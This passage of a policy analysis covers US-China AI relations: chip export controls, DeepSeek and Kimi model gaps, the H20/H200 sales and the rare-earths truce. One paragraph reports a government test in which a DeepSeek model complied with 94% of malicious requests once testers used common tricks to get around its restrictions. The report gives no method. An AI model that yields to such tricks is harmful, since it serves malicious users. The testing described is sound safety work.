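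Xi made the complaint again in Lima. He told Biden that "small yard, high fence", the phrase Sullivan used to defend the controls, was not how a major country should behave. He also listed China's right to development, alongside Taiwan, among four red lines that Washington should not cross. He accepted the nuclear pledge at the same meeting, apparently without linking it to the restrictions.

Sixteen days later, in December 2024, the Commerce Department announced export controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry called them economic coercion. The next day it banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. Chinese industry associations warned their members that American chips were no longer safe or reliable, and within a week Chinese regulators opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia. Chinese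 producers lost sales because of the export ban, so it is stronger evidence of Beijing's anger than the ministry's language. But Beijing retaliated in trade and did not withdraw from the nuclear statement.

### What the pledge cost China

China protested against the technology restrictions in both Geneva and Lima, but in Lima it also agreed to the nuclear pledge. One explanation is that the pledge required the same of both countries and would not have preserved an American advantage, so Xi had no reason to refuse it as an attempt to freeze China's position. The 1963 test ban also had identical terms for everyone, but it was a heavier burden for China than for the United States, and the pledge was not.

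MacCarthy and Schonander argue instead that neither country's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other's, and that the two governments negotiated only "the timing and context of the announcement". On this account, each side promised what it already intended to do. That seems especially likely for China, where the Communist Party closely guards its command of the armed forces and Xi chairs the commission that runs them. The statement included no inspections and no definition of human control, so it gave the United States no access to Chinese systems and left plenty of room for interpretation.

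Washington had asked for the pledge months before Beijing agreed to it, and that delay needs explaining if the pledge required so little of China. Chinese officials may have held back an easy concession until it could improve a leaders' meeting, or they may have disliked appearing to follow an American lead. Both explanations are consistent with an easy pledge, because an announcement can be worth bargaining over even when the policy behind it is not in doubt.

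The simpler explanation for Beijing's agreement to the Lima statement is that it had to give up little, but it may also have agreed because the statement didn't freeze China's position. These explanations are hard to separate because accepting a freeze would itself mean giving up a lot. To test them, Washington would have had to offer something demanding but even-handed, such as a limit on training that allowed China to catch up, and it made no such offer in 2024. The Lima statement is evidence against the strong claim that Beijing will refuse every commitment on AI until Washington lifts the chip controls. It is poor evidence of how Beijing would answer a request to slow its own AI development. At Geneva, where the Americans wanted to discuss the most advanced systems, Chinese officials brought up the restrictions, and by the American account they wanted some of them removed before they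 would go further.

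## DeepSeek and the narrowing gap

In 2024 American officials could assume in negotiations that the US was well ahead in AI. That became harder in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before answering it. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it a "Sputnik moment", according to Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA*. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model at a reported cost of under $6 million, using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules.

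### What R1 showed about the controls

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first experimented with a smaller model on older A100s, then used 512 H800s to train R1 from V3.

Nvidia slowed the H800's chip-to-chip links to keep it outside the October 2022 rules, and sold it to China until Washington dropped the link-speed test a year later. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic presumed that DeepSeek's H800s had reached China in that interval. If so, the purchases were legal, and R1 mainly exposed a gap in the 2022 rules that Washington had already closed. It was a poor test of the 2023 rules because a company can keep training on chips it bought before a ban.

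DeepSeek's famous cost figure of $5.576 million covers less than many people assumed. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3 by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. As the company acknowledged, the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes R1's training, which took about 147,000 chip-hours, or just under $300,000 at the same rent. A newcomer would have to spend far more to build such a company, because it would also have to pay for staff, chips and failed experiments.

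*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took eleven times as many GPU hours to train, on better chips, and performed no better. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), so it skips most of the arithmetic that a conventional model of its size would need. DeepSeek's engineers also made the chips exchange data while calculating, which avoided much of the delay caused by the slow links between its H800 chips.

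It is uncertain how many chips DeepSeek owned in total. Amodei repeated an estimate of about 50,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. That figure included about 10,000 H100s, which he thought DeepSeek must have obtained through smugglers or intermediaries abroad. He added that DeepSeek had confirmed none of this.

In a July 2024 interview, six months before R1, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said that money had "never been the problem" and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of that disadvantage to weaker model design and training, and half to getting less out of their data. R1 suggests that DeepSeek then closed much of the gap in methods. It doesn't contradict his complaint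 about chips, because a team that does well with few chips might do better with more.

### Amodei and a Chinese engineer disagree

Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He told ChinaTalk that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls roughly fourfold each year, and that DeepSeek was about where one would expect given that trend. He expected models of that quality to soon be cheap for everyone, while the leading companies would spend much more on stronger ones. A Chinese company would then need millions of chips to keep up. Amodei conceded that the controls were never likely to keep a company from getting a few tens of thousands. But a million would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he thought the controls could prevent purchases on that scale.

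He also explained the purpose of the lead. If the US were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of that time making its own systems safe. He accepted that Huawei would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to come by 2030. He doubted that the two governments would agree to a pause without much stronger evidence of danger, and he told people who wanted one that they should first produce that evidence.

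Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translates a reply by an anonymous Chinese AI engineer that circulated widely in China. The engineer agreed with Amodei that R1 was predictable, writing that DeepSeek had no revolutionary design and that any team with enough money and skill could have done the same by following a known path. He thought DeepSeek could have reached a similar level without any access to OpenAI's data. In his view, the controls would delay some Chinese breakthroughs, but investors, suppliers and alternative hardware would eventually overcome them. He saw AI as more like energy or cloud computing, which spread everywhere, than nuclear weapons, which one country can try to keep from another.

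The two men disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. The engineer concedes a delay, which is all Amodei's argument requires. They disagree about whether a few years matter. A delay until 2030 could be decisive if the first country to build very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, but it will matter much less if AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Amodei's reason for wanting a lead also gives Chinese readers direct support for the freeze reading. Geopolitechs found that many Chinese engineers thought he wasn't entirely wrong but was "small-minded". One of them wrote that blowing out someone else's candle would not make his own shine brighter.

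### How far behind Chinese models are

By the summer of 2026, estimates of the capability gap ranged from a couple of weeks to a year and a half. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more" on industry benchmarks for mathematics, reasoning, programming and long autonomous tasks.

Three months later Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In his report "China has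 caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind.

Moonshot AI itself claimed less in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), writing that K3 "still trails" the same two American models overall and that users would notice the difference. The technical report contains the same admission, according to Cai Cuihong, the Fudan professor whom Guancha.cn interviewed in August. Moonshot's table of results is mixed. K3 scored 42 on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, against 35 for Fable 5 and 39 for Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5 against 53.3 for Fable 5 and 44.5 for Sol. Moonshot ran many of these tests itself and has a product to sell, so its admission deserves more trust than the scores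 in its favour.

The blogger Zvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that the model does better on benchmarks than in practical use. He notes that its preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, falls exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so by that measure K3 did not suddenly catch up.

The longest estimate comes from a purported transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang's May 2026 meeting with investors, which spread online that July. According to the summary in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the computing power. He reportedly hoped to cut the gap to between three and six months. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports from meeting minutes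 that Liang called resources the biggest difference between the two countries. Liang had little to gain by exaggerating the gap to investors, though he may have preferred to blame it on a shortage of resources. Days after the comments went viral, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending its next funding round, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

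Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has also said that the gap "may be widening", Egypt Independent reported. He and Liang were comparing whole companies or industries, while Fedasiuk was judging the best Chinese model just after its release. The gap looks smallest then and grows again with the next American release. American companies may also have stronger models they have not yet released.

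A model's safeguards can lag even when its capability does not. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an updated version of R1, an earlier DeepSeek model, and found that it complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Results like this give Washington a reason to discuss safety with Beijing however small the capability gap becomes.

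### The compute lead

The difference in chips is much larger. Most of the public estimates come from people with a stake in the controls. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) asked the Senate banking committee in June for tighter controls, citing figures from two American think tanks. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and also wants tighter controls, published its figures in a policy paper in May. OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* reports a comparison from the Chinese side, taken from the leaked Liang transcript.

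| Source | What it compares | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Huawei's output of AI computing capacity in 2026 with American output | about 1–2% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, cited by Feith | Nvidia's leading chips with Huawei's best | 5 to 8 times as powerful, perhaps 17 times by 2027 |
| Anthropic, reported by The Decoder | Huawei's total computing capacity with Nvidia's | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
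| Liang, reported by OKdiario | Huawei's Ascend 950 with an Nvidia chip | four Huawei chips to one |

Liang did not say which task he had in mind, so his ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip is rough, but it can be used to check the American figures. According to Chan, Huawei expects to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, which would equal about 190,000 Nvidia chips at Liang's ratio. The Institute for Progress estimates Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and American output at 6.89 million. Even 190,000 is less than 3% of the American total. Liang is a Huawei customer and the Institute advocates export controls, so they want different policies, but both sets of figures put Huawei's output at a small fraction of America's.

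The falling percentage Anthropic gives for Huawei doesn't mean that Huawei will make less. If Nvidia's capacity tripled while Huawei's grew by half, Huawei's share would drop from 4% to 2%.

China also has more chips than Huawei makes. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all Chinese computing power. These smuggled chips and older legal purchases help explain why Parrack's estimate of the overall American advantage, nine to one, is much lower than the ratios for new production.

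The controls are only one cause of the American lead. Chan points out that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If the controls disappeared, Alibaba would buy better chips, but it could not match that spending. The controls on chipmaking equipment do more to limit Huawei. Without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, Chinese factories have to make several passes with older ones, which makes each finished chip cost more. In the leaked transcript, Liang says the software for Chinese chips is good enough and that production capacity is the bottleneck.

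### How models stay close while chip stocks diverge

A large shortage of chips can cause a fairly short delay. As a rough example, suppose a model's quality depends on its developer's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Amodei estimates that efficiency improves fourfold a year. If the leading developers also tripled their computing power each year, a figure invented for this example, the frontier would advance twelvefold a year. A follower with the same methods and always a twentieth of the computing power would be about 14 months behind, because 12 to the power of 1.2 is roughly 20. With a fortieth, it would be about 18 months behind.

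Doubling the American advantage in chips therefore adds less than four months to the delay. This result depends on how fast the leaders' computing power is assumed to grow. If it did not grow at all, a follower with a twentieth of it would be just over two years behind. But in either case, the delay grows much more slowly than the ratio of chips.

Better methods can recover some of that time. Moonshot claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as its predecessor, K2. In the example, a gain of that size recovers a little over four months if American developers have not made the same gain. Chan describes ways Chinese developers save computing power, such as storing parameters as less precise numbers or activating only part of a model at a time. They also benefit from smuggled chips, rented computing power abroad and distillation, though Chan thinks distillation cannot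 explain all of their progress.

A developer also needs only a small part of a country's chips to train one good model; V3 used 2,048. The country's other chips serve customers, run experiments or belong to competitors, so a country with few chips can still come close to the frontier if it concentrates them. China has not concentrated them much. In extracts from the unconfirmed transcript, translated by Momentum Works, Liang complains that the US has perhaps three companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, while China has "far too many". He also attributes part of the gap to a lack of carefully labelled training data. He thinks Chinese companies can largely fix this within a year, and doing so depends more on time than on chips.

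### Did the controls fail?

Cai said in August that K3 showed the controls had failed to keep Chinese models from approaching the global frontier. Feith had argued in June that the controls were working, because Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia and Chinese developers were complaining of shortages. He also counted the smuggling as a sign of success, arguing that nobody would smuggle chips they could do without. Both are right about the evidence they choose, which is models for Cai and chips for Feith.

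In December 2024, the Commerce Department aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. Judging whether the controls achieved the first aim requires knowing how good Chinese models would have been with unrestricted access to chips. Liang's complaints, before and after R1, suggest they would have been better. Still, K3 fits poorly with Amodei's early 2025 prediction that the controls would matter more as training runs grew. Eighteen months later, the two best models in Moonshot's comparison were American, but a Chinese company had come close to them.

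On the second aim, Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run, because they persuaded Beijing to build its own supply chain. Feith replies that self-reliance is an old policy and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls. Chan agrees that the policy is old, dating its national chip targets to 2014, but argues that American restrictions made it a priority. This argument is compatible with Feith's examples. The controls could have made China try harder and also made success more difficult.

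### What a smaller gap does to Beijing's view of an offer

The record gives little support to the idea that a country is more willing to negotiate when it feels less vulnerable. China attended the Geneva talks eight months before R1, and the two governments agreed to revive the dialogue only in May 2026, sixteen months after R1 and two months before K3. Tariffs and other disputes affected the timing, so these dates don't rule out a small effect from the narrowing gap.

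Cai's interview gives a similar impression. The American scholar Gary Marcus argues that near-parity makes the race unwinnable and that both countries should cooperate. Asked about him, Cai agreed that the two countries should keep some room for cooperation, but said it could not replace competition, because chips, computing power and military applications remain scarce and strategically valuable even when models spread easily. Even after K3, she evidently did not think China could safely open its core technology to negotiation.

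The evidence is better that China's success changed how Chinese writers describe American motives. Days before R1's release, the foreign ministry called the diffusion rule malicious suppression, and the scholar Lü Xiang expected it to backfire on Nvidia. By late March, in Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025), Lü said the US was "in a state of panic over China's AI development". The newspaper itself summarized American thinking as "China must not lead." In August 2026, Guancha.cn introduced Cai's interview by referring to American alarm "close to panic".

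Lü was responding to chip controls, and neither article discusses an offer of restraint. State media would also have welcomed any sign of American weakness, whatever China's leaders privately thought. But a reader who believes that Washington restricts chips out of fear can easily attribute an offer to slow down to the same fear. That suspicion is somewhat reasonable, since a mutual halt is worth more to a country that expects to lose its lead than to one that expects to keep it. A smaller gap could therefore strengthen the belief that such an offer is meant to freeze the American lead, even though there is less of a lead to freeze.

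China might also prefer to wait. If it is six months behind today and expects to be three months behind next year, a halt agreed next year would lock in a smaller disadvantage. China's refusal of the 1963 test ban, a year before its first nuclear explosion, is a precedent. Liang said in July 2024 that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever, but he was talking about originality in research, not diplomatic strategy. Cai doesn't recommend delaying negotiations either. Officials who had decided to wait would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of a clear statement is only weak evidence that they haven't.

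Waiting makes sense only if China expects the gap to shrink. The benchmark results of 2026 support that expectation, while the chip estimates and Tang's warning count against it. The Global Times article rests on the assumption that American pressure helps China catch up, and quotes Lü as saying that blockades will force Chinese companies to speed up their own research. Cai is more cautious, expecting higher costs first, then more use of domestic substitutes, and a leap in capability only after a long time, if at all. She warns that if Chinese companies merely duplicate one another's work or produce inferior substitutes, pressure "may instead entrench the technology gap". An official who took that warning seriously would have a reason to bargain over chips soon, while Washington was still worried about K3.

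## When Washington eased controls: the H20, the H200 and the rare-earths truce

In 2025 and 2026, Washington twice agreed to let Nvidia sell China AI chips that it had been withholding, first the H20 and then the more powerful H200. It did not ask China to restrain its AI development in return. Beijing steered its companies away from the H20 and let in only a small number of H200s. Between these two decisions, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed that Washington would suspend a new export rule and Beijing would suspend its new controls on rare earths. That agreement was still in force more than a year later.

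### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 rules. It made the chip much slower at arithmetic than its best products but kept the fast memory. Training requires a lot of arithmetic, while inference (running a finished model for users) depends more on how quickly a chip can read the model's parameters from memory. *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a Phenomenal World commentary critical of both governments, points out that the H20 was therefore weak for training but valuable for inference.

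In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if China went without them. The administration relented in July. Huang later agreed to give the US government 15% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. By December Nvidia's competitor AMD had licences for some of its MI308 chips and was ready to pay the same share, Pakistan Today reported.

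A 15% fee does not make the H20 less dangerous, so a Chinese official could conclude that the chip had never been much of a threat, or that Washington would trade its security for money. American security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, calling the reversal "a strategic misstep".

Lutnick defended the sales on CNBC that July, saying the US wanted to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. Developers who write for Nvidia's software, CUDA, have to rework their programs before they can use Huawei's chips, and the longer they stay with Nvidia, the more there is to rework. If Washington then cut off the supply, it would do more damage than if they had never bought the chips. Huang had made much the same case less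 bluntly. Lutnick also connected the sales to negotiations over Chinese rare-earth magnets, so the H20 was already part of a trade bargain.

On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor, a hidden feature that would let an outsider track, control or disable it. The regulator pointed to proposals in Congress to make exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one, but the proposals it cited did exist. A chip that reports its location is much less threatening than one that an American can switch off, but a buyer might reasonably worry that Congress would ask for the second feature after getting the first.

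In August Chinese authorities advised companies against buying the H20, especially for government work. Phenomenal World attributes the guidance to anger at Lutnick's remark about "addiction", which it says recalls Britain forcing China to accept opium imports in the nineteenth century. Press reports in September described an order to stop buying one Nvidia model, the RTX Pro 6000D, so Phenomenal World overstates the restriction when it says the regulator banned all Nvidia chips a few weeks after the August guidance.

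The timing fits the anger explanation, but Beijing had other reasons. Lutnick had publicly described the dependence that self-reliance is meant to prevent, and regulators could have acted on what he said even if it hadn't insulted them. Beijing was also still limiting imports of a better Nvidia chip more than a year later, when any anger would have faded.

### The terms for the H200

The H200 is a far stronger chip for training than the H20. In early December 2025, days before Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, Huang said he did not know whether China would take it. Pakistan Today reported that he expected China to reject any chip Nvidia had deliberately weakened. The same week, a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian whether China would buy AMD's MI308. Lin made no commitment and said he hoped the US would take "concrete actions"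 to keep supply chains stable.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the US for domestic use.
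- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips.

The chips therefore had to pass through the US on their way to China, and Washington charged a 25% tariff when they entered. The stop at an American laboratory did little to reassure a regulator already worried about backdoors.

The volume limit also protected part of the American lead in compute. Chinese buyers could get at most one H200 for every two that went to American customers, who could also buy newer chips. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* places the H200 two generations behind Nvidia's latest line. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, made a more polite version of Lutnick's argument in January, when he said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American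 technology ecosystem".

The approvals were also hard to reconcile with the military reasons Washington had given for the controls since 2022. Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military since January 2025, yet the Commerce Department cleared it to buy 150,000 chips. A Chinese reader could take this as a sign that the military reasons had been a pretext, though American officials may have thought that selling older chips under strict conditions was an acceptable risk.

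On 14 July 2026, seven months after Trump's announcement, Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

### Who held the chips back

In November Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence records that the Commerce Department normally keeps confidential. The records cover the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, and make it possible to check how much of the shortfall came from American licensing. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure ever under the export control law. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press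 report, gives the totals up to 11 May 2026.

The Chinese limits are less certain. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites unnamed people for the size of the stockpile and a report by The Information, a technology publication, for how many H200s Beijing might admit.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD applied to sell | more than 3.4 million |
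| Washington approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Beijing might admit, as reported in July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |

Washington had approved only about a quarter of the chips in the applications. It was strictest with Alibaba, which got permission for 75,000 out of roughly 950,000, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they asked for. But if Beijing meant to admit fewer than 200,000, approving the other 2.5 million would have made little difference. By November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Even if Alibaba was one of them, it had obtained far fewer than the 75,000 Washington had approved.

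Broadband Breakfast quotes Nvidia as saying that review and licensing took more than half a year, so American procedure probably accounts for most of the delay until the spring. By mid-May, companies had permission for nearly 880,000 chips, yet two months later Kessler still called exports minimal. Testing and other licence conditions may have slowed deliveries in those months, but Beijing's reluctance was the larger obstacle. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, also said that China had largely refused to accept the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

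The figure of 600,000 chips for the Hong Kong stockpile is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended in October, which would be only $4,000 per chip if spread over the whole stockpile. Unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, or more than $110,000 per chip. Nvidia therefore can't have booked most of the stockpile as sales that quarter at close to a normal price. It may still have owned the chips, or the unnamed sources may have overstated the number. Even half that number would exceed the total Beijing was reportedly ready to let in.

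On 17 November Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips, including those Washington had already approved, and gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before over personal relationships, one of them with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating for possibly diverting chips to China. He was back as chief executive within two weeks, with Trump's help. On 3 December he testified before the Senate banking committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, also attacked the sales.

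Chinese commentators had expected the easing to be temporary. "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses," Huo Jianguo, the former head of a commerce research academy, said of Washington's controls in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). State media had an interest in printing this, and in this case Nvidia stopped the sales. But who cuts off the supply makes little difference to a company planning a data centre. The H20 had already gone from legal to restricted and back within four months.

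### Who supplies China's AI servers

Beijing could be selective because Chinese chipmakers were taking over the domestic market. The Taipei research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon would win nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the share of Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21%. The Korea Times, which reports these projections, quotes Chan as saying that Beijing's growing confidence in its own chips was "the biggest thing that's changed".

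Market share is weak evidence of whether Chinese chips are good enough. Foreign suppliers lose share when governments on either side block their products, however much customers want them. Their share could also fall from 34% to 21% in a year without any drop in sales, if the whole market grew by about 60%.

Chinese companies evidently still wanted Nvidia's products. The unofficial price of an H200 server roughly tripled in the year to October 2026. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complied with export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The companies wanted computing power quickly, but the government also wanted customers for Huawei and Cambricon. If Beijing had let companies buy freely, Nvidia might have regained much of the market before domestic chips could improve.

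The reported import policy is meant to satisfy both. Officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the Global Times that domestic chips can already handle many inference tasks. Training, he said, requires thousands or tens of thousands of chips to work together reliably for months, and a company that changes hardware also has to adapt its software. He thought the H20s and H200s already in China could support current operations for another six to twelve months, but that companies would struggle to expand their clusters for the next generation of models.

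Beijing admitted some American chips where Chinese products were weakest and protected its own industry where Chinese products were good enough. This is ordinary industrial policy and doesn't depend on any particular theory about American motives, though Lutnick's remark will have made the policy easier to defend.

### The truce in South Korea

Any hope in Washington that its concession on the H20 would bring one from Beijing was disappointed in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List or on a related list of military buyers. Until then, a listed Chinese group could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule closed that route and brought thousands of companies under the controls at once.

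On 9 October China announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, missiles and chipmaking machines. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods, even those made outside China, if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the goods' value. Beijing also said it would decide case by case whether to allow exports used to make the most advanced chips. Washington had long claimed similar authority over foreign products that contain American technology.

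Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October. The Chinese commerce ministry announced that day that the US would suspend its ownership rule and China would suspend its controls of 9 October, both for one year. The White House published its version two days later, with the same suspensions. Both texts also included lower American tariffs and a pause in the port fees that each country charged the other's ships. The White House added that China would issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, a promise the ministry had not mentioned. Neither text limited AI development, and the chip controls of 2022 to 2024 stayed in place.

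In November 2025 Beijing also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, although the American chip controls that had provoked the ban remained.

Neither side had to trust the other much, because each had a measure only weeks old that its own ministry could suspend with a notice and restore just as quickly. Exporters would have noticed at once if either government had kept enforcing its rule. The suspensions ran for the same length of time, so neither country had to go first. Both measures also did harm, because American manufacturers needed the metals and Chinese groups needed their subsidiaries to be able to buy American goods. As Chan told NDTV, Washington "has to tread carefully" because Beijing now has sharper ways to retaliate, and American AI data centres also rely on many Chinese components.

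The H20 and H200 sales had almost none of these features. Washington acted first, Beijing had promised nothing, and the benefit to China depended on a licence that Washington could withdraw. But the truce also achieved less than it appears to, because it mostly returned the two countries to where they had been in September 2025. Governments find it easier to drop a new threat than an established policy, and Washington and Beijing can both make new threats when they want something to trade. The Busan exchange is therefore weak evidence that Washington would give up controls it has kept since 2022.

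The truce lasted into a second year. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of the rare-earth controls (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* gives 10 January 2027 as the new end date for the tariff truce. A week after the 9 November extension, the Commerce Department imposed licence requirements on some overseas data centres that rent advanced American chips to Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry said this violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. But Beijing thought the truce was worth keeping for the moment, and on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January (The Straits Times, 2026, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*).

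### The MATCH Act

Beijing reacted much more strongly to the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment that members of both houses of Congress introduced in April 2026. It would press allies, above all Japan and the Netherlands, to restrict sales of this equipment to China as tightly as the US does. If they did not do so within months, Washington could impose controls on their exports itself. The bill would also require licences for servicing equipment. Its most prominent target is ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which Chinese factories use to print their more advanced chips.

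China started to resist the bill before it reached a vote. On 13 April it issued a decree against "improper" foreign measures that apply outside the country imposing them. The decree lets Beijing put people who promote or carry out such measures on a "malicious entity list" and makes lawsuits possible. After the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, the commerce ministry promised to "decisively take necessary measures" if it became law. According to TimesLIVE, Chinese officials also complained privately. They summoned American diplomats in China, called US chip industry representatives to the embassy in Washington and raised the bill in meetings before the May summit. The report of the summons relies on one unnamed person, but private complaints are better evidence than editorials because Beijing gains no publicity from them.

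An imported H200 adds one chip to China's supply, while a lithography machine can print chips for years. Liang of DeepSeek reportedly named production capacity as the bottleneck for Chinese chips. China could also lose some of its existing capacity if engineers from ASML or Tokyo Electron could no longer service machines in Chinese factories. Fedasiuk, who once advised the State Department on China, told TimesLIVE that Beijing understands its chipmaking industry is "extremely vulnerable" to American controls. Buying most of its AI servers from domestic suppliers makes a country even more dependent on the machines those suppliers use.

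The bill's prospects have since improved because the Senate version became part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told The Korea Times that Chinese officials would see any new controls as a violation of the Busan agreement and retaliate with tighter restrictions on rare earths.

That weakens the MATCH Act as evidence that Beijing is especially concerned about equipment. Governments usually fight a new restriction harder than they ask for relief from an old one, and the H200 sales offered relief. The MATCH Act is better compared with the November rule on rented chips, since both add restrictions, and Beijing threatened countermeasures against both. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The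 Vanguard USA. Nvidia's licensed sales to China had brought in $2.4 billion in their best quarter. Even allowing for the rule's effect on non-Chinese customers, access to the newest chips abroad was probably worth far more to China than the older chips Washington would let into the country.

Beijing seems to object most to losing access to products China cannot yet make, such as advanced lithography machines and the newest processors. China can partly replace the H200. Chinese chips do not match it for training, but they are close enough in many other uses for the government to refuse large imports.

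### An offer with no AI terms

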